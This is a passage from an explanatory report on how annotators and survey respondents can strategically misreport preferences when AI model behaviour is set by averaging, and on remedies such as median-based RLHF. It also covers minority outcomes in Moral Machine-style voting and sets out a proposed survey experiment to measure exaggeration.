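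These scores can differ greatly from average ratings. Suppose 60 annotators would rate response A 6 and response B 5, while another 40 would rate A 1 and B 9. B would have the higher average rating, 6.6 to 4. But if everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. The scores may still partly reflect how strong preferences are if people with weak preferences sometimes pick the other response.

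Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that standard RLHF in effect combines people's preferences with the Borda count, which gives a response one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting model predicts the actual number of wins for each response. Responses with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank responses by how often they won. The Borda count gives the same ranking because each point represents a win over one alternative.

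An annotator comparing pairs of responses cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer B to A, but they can lower A's score by lying about a third response. For example, five annotators might compare all three pairs of responses A, B and C. Three prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five think C is the worst. If the two who prefer B pick C over A, B gets the highest score instead of A.

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
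|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Two annotators pick C over A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The insincere choices also train the model to overrate C. Real annotators seldom know which other responses are competing or what their colleagues will choose, so this tactic is hard to use. Few voters in the Bonn experiment used it unless they could see their colleagues' votes. The risk is greater if a group of annotators shares a cause and can coordinate, for example by always rejecting responses that criticise a particular government.

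### A median for each preference

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much damage insincere annotators could do and how to prevent it. It assumes that how much an annotator likes a response is a sum of the response's features, weighted by how much that annotator values each one. The developer wants the AI model to behave in the way that annotators like best on average.

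This example adds a third annotator to one of their examples. Ada cares only about detail, Ben cares only about warmth, and Cleo cares about both. The developer must choose between response X, which has 0.5 units of each, and response Y, which has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.6 |
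| Median | 1 | 0.8 |

With the average weights, X scores 0.63 and Y scores 0.5, so the developer chooses X, but Ada prefers Y. If she makes her choices as though she disliked warmth, with a weight of −1, the average weight on warmth falls to 0.27. X then scores only 0.47, and the developer chooses Y. Ada gets the result she wants by inventing a dislike of warmth, which doesn't matter to her, without exaggerating her liking for detail.

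The median defeats this tactic. The median weight on warmth is 0.8 whether Ada reports 0 or −1, so X wins either way.

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn this into a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It uses each annotator's choices alone to estimate that person's weights, along with a range of weights that could plausibly explain those choices. It then takes the median of each weight across annotators and picks the behaviour that does best when the plausible medians are least favourable to it. This caution is needed because a few dozen comparisons reveal a person's weights only roughly.

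The method is only approximately strategy-proof, because errors in the estimates can let an annotator gain by lying. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each annotator makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves the limit. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, adding detail always makes a response colder in tone.

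Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without an assumption of this kind, any fully strategy-proof method (one where no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences) can produce a model that satisfies people only 1/*k* as well as the best one would, where *k* is the number of annotators. The proof uses a classic theorem from voting theory, which shows that the only strategy-proof rules are those that follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. With ten annotators, following one person whose wishes conflict with everybody else's may achieve only a tenth of the possible satisfaction.

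But they also show that ignoring the problem can be worse. Under one existing method, a single insincere annotator who disagrees with everyone else can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. They constructed this worst case to prove the point, so it doesn't show how often annotators behave this way.

The median method has a smaller cost of its own. Apart from constants and some minor terms, Kleine Buening and colleagues limit the loss to

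√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of annotators and *n* the number of comparisons each of them makes. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. That can only be right if preferences are spread fairly evenly around the average. If they are lopsided, the median and the average stay apart however many annotators there are.

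The other term reflects errors in the estimates, and it grows with the number of annotators. To keep it constant while doubling the number of annotators, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. These figures come from an upper limit on the loss, so the actual loss could be lower. Still, they suggest that the method suits a small panel of committed annotators better than a crowd who each make a few comparisons.

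Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that reward honesty, or giving more weight over time to those who prove accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Rewarding accuracy makes sense when a question has a right answer, but it could penalise people for holding unusual values.

### Averaging moral priorities

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) averaged people's preferences directly. It used more than 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors, about 14 each, to Moral Machine, a website that asks which people a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid an accident. The method estimates how much weight each visitor gives to different features of the people at risk, then averages those weights across all visitors to decide new cases.

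Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how this kind of averaging affects the smaller of two groups. Even when everyone is honest, the proportion of disputed cases in which the smaller group gets its way is lower than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

Suppose, for example, that 70 per cent of people care only about saving more lives, and 30 per cent care only about sparing people who obey traffic laws. Averaging gives weights of 0.7 on lives and 0.3 on obeying the law. In a disputed case, one option has an advantage of *L* in lives and the other has an advantage of *W* in lawfulness. The car takes the minority's preferred option only if 0.3*W* is greater than 0.7*L*, so *W* must be more than 2.3 times *L*. If *L* and *W* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens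 in 21 per cent of disputes.

If the minority instead wanted the exact opposite of what the majority wants, it would win no disputes, because the average would be a weaker version of the majority's preference.

Both groups can also misreport. Suppose all weights must be between −1 and 1, and the members of each group answer alike.

| What the majority reports (lives, law) | What the minority reports (lives, law) | Average weights | Disputes the minority wins |
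|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (honest) | 0, 1 (honest) | 0.7, 0.3 | 21% |
| 1, 0 (honest) | −1, 1 | 0.4, 0.3 | 37.5% |
| 1, −0.43 | −1, 1 | 0.4, 0 | 0% |

The minority gains at first by pretending that it would rather save fewer lives. But the majority can respond by pretending to favour people who break the law, just enough to cancel the minority's weight on lawfulness. The minority can't counter this because it already reports the highest weight it can. The car now behaves exactly as the majority wants, so neither group has any reason to change its answers.

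Feffer and colleagues found that, in their model, the majority wins every dispute whenever a stable outcome exists, though one does not always exist. This seems to conflict with the argument that averaging protects minorities. That argument holds when people choose a single number, because a majority that already answers at the end of the scale can't push the average any further. When people choose several weights, the majority can use a weight it doesn't care about to cancel the minority's influence.

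The median would not help this minority. If everyone is honest, the median weights are 1 on lives and 0 on obeying the law, because 70 per cent of people hold exactly those priorities. Using the median removes the reason to lie, but the minority gets the same result as when both groups lie under averaging.

An organiser who wants the minority to win its proportional share could let the priorities of one randomly chosen person decide each case. The minority would then win 30 per cent of disputes, and nobody could gain by misreporting. But a self-driving car could then handle two identical accidents differently, which few people would accept. Random choice might be more acceptable for a chatbot choosing between two harmless styles of answer.

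### Matching the remedy to the process

The right precaution depends on what participants can do to distort the result.

| How people take part | How they could distort the result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on statements that compete for places | Voting against acceptable statements to make room for favourites | Adopt every statement that passes a fixed level of support |
| Ranking responses for a company to interpret | Ranking a decent rival last or overstating objections | Count only each person's first choice between two responses |
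| Rating criteria on a scale that the company averages | Giving a 10 to criteria that matter only moderately | Use the median, and have several people rate every criterion |
| Choosing between pairs of responses | Picking a bad response over the main rival | Assign pairs at random and estimate each annotator's preferences separately |
| Reporting moral priorities that organisers average | Inventing priorities that cancel the other side's | Random choice of a person, if inconsistent decisions are tolerable |
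| Sending an AI agent to deliberate | Telling it to be stubborn or wordy | Give all agents the same negotiating style and length limit |

If the vote on the chatbot's rules had accepted every statement that reached a fixed level of support, statements would not have competed for places, and someone who found a rule acceptable would have had no reason to vote against it. The organisers could also have sorted people into groups by their answers to separate questions, so that nobody could switch groups by voting differently.

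Each remedy discards information or adds work. A single choice between two responses, for example, omits the other two in OpenAI's rankings. A budget of credits, as in quadratic voting, would preserve more information about how strongly people feel than a median does, but it also has drawbacks. Companies therefore need to know how much people exaggerate before they adopt a remedy.

### A direct test

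A developer could test whether people state more extreme preferences when they expect averaging by adding an experiment to its next survey. Everyone would answer the same questions about a model's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer would randomly assign people to three groups, telling the first that it will average their answers, the second that it will use the median, and the third nothing about how it will combine them. It would then compare how far each group's answers are from 50, the midpoint of the scale.

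The main test of strategic exaggeration compares people who are told their answers will be averaged with people who are told the median will be used. A third group, which isn't told how answers will be combined, shows how people respond to an ordinary survey. If this group's answers are as extreme as the average group's, and both are more extreme than the median group's, many people probably assume averaging without being told. If its answers resemble the median group's, a company that doesn't mention averaging has less reason to worry about exaggeration.

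The number of people required depends on how much the distances vary and how small a difference the organisers want to detect. For a standard deviation of σ and a difference of δ, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 5 points, the formula gives 392 people per group, so three groups of 400, or 1,200 people in all, would be enough. That is only slightly more than took part in either the vote on the chatbot's rules or OpenAI's 2025 survey.

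This is a cautious estimate. Distances from the midpoint range from 0 to 50, so their standard deviation can't be much above 25, even if half of the answers are at the midpoint and half at the ends. If the distances were spread evenly, the standard deviation would be about 14 points and 130 people per group would be enough. Detecting a difference of only 2 points could take as many as 2,450 people per group.

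The questions should divide people, so that most respondents can guess that the average will be near 50. If nearly everyone wants 90, there is little room to exaggerate upwards, and someone who wants 70 may answer 50 to pull the average down, which would look like moderation. The organisers should also check that people understood the rule. The answers must have a real effect on the model, because otherwise people have no reason to exaggerate under any rule.

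Respondents should also know roughly how many others are answering. OpenAI's criteria had about 17 raters each, and a person may see more reason to exaggerate in a group of that size than in one of 1,000. To test whether people exaggerate less when each answer counts for less, the organisers could tell half of each group that they will combine answers in batches of 20, and the other half that they will combine all the answers together. With 400 people per group, each half would contain only 200, so the organisers would need larger groups to measure the difference reliably.
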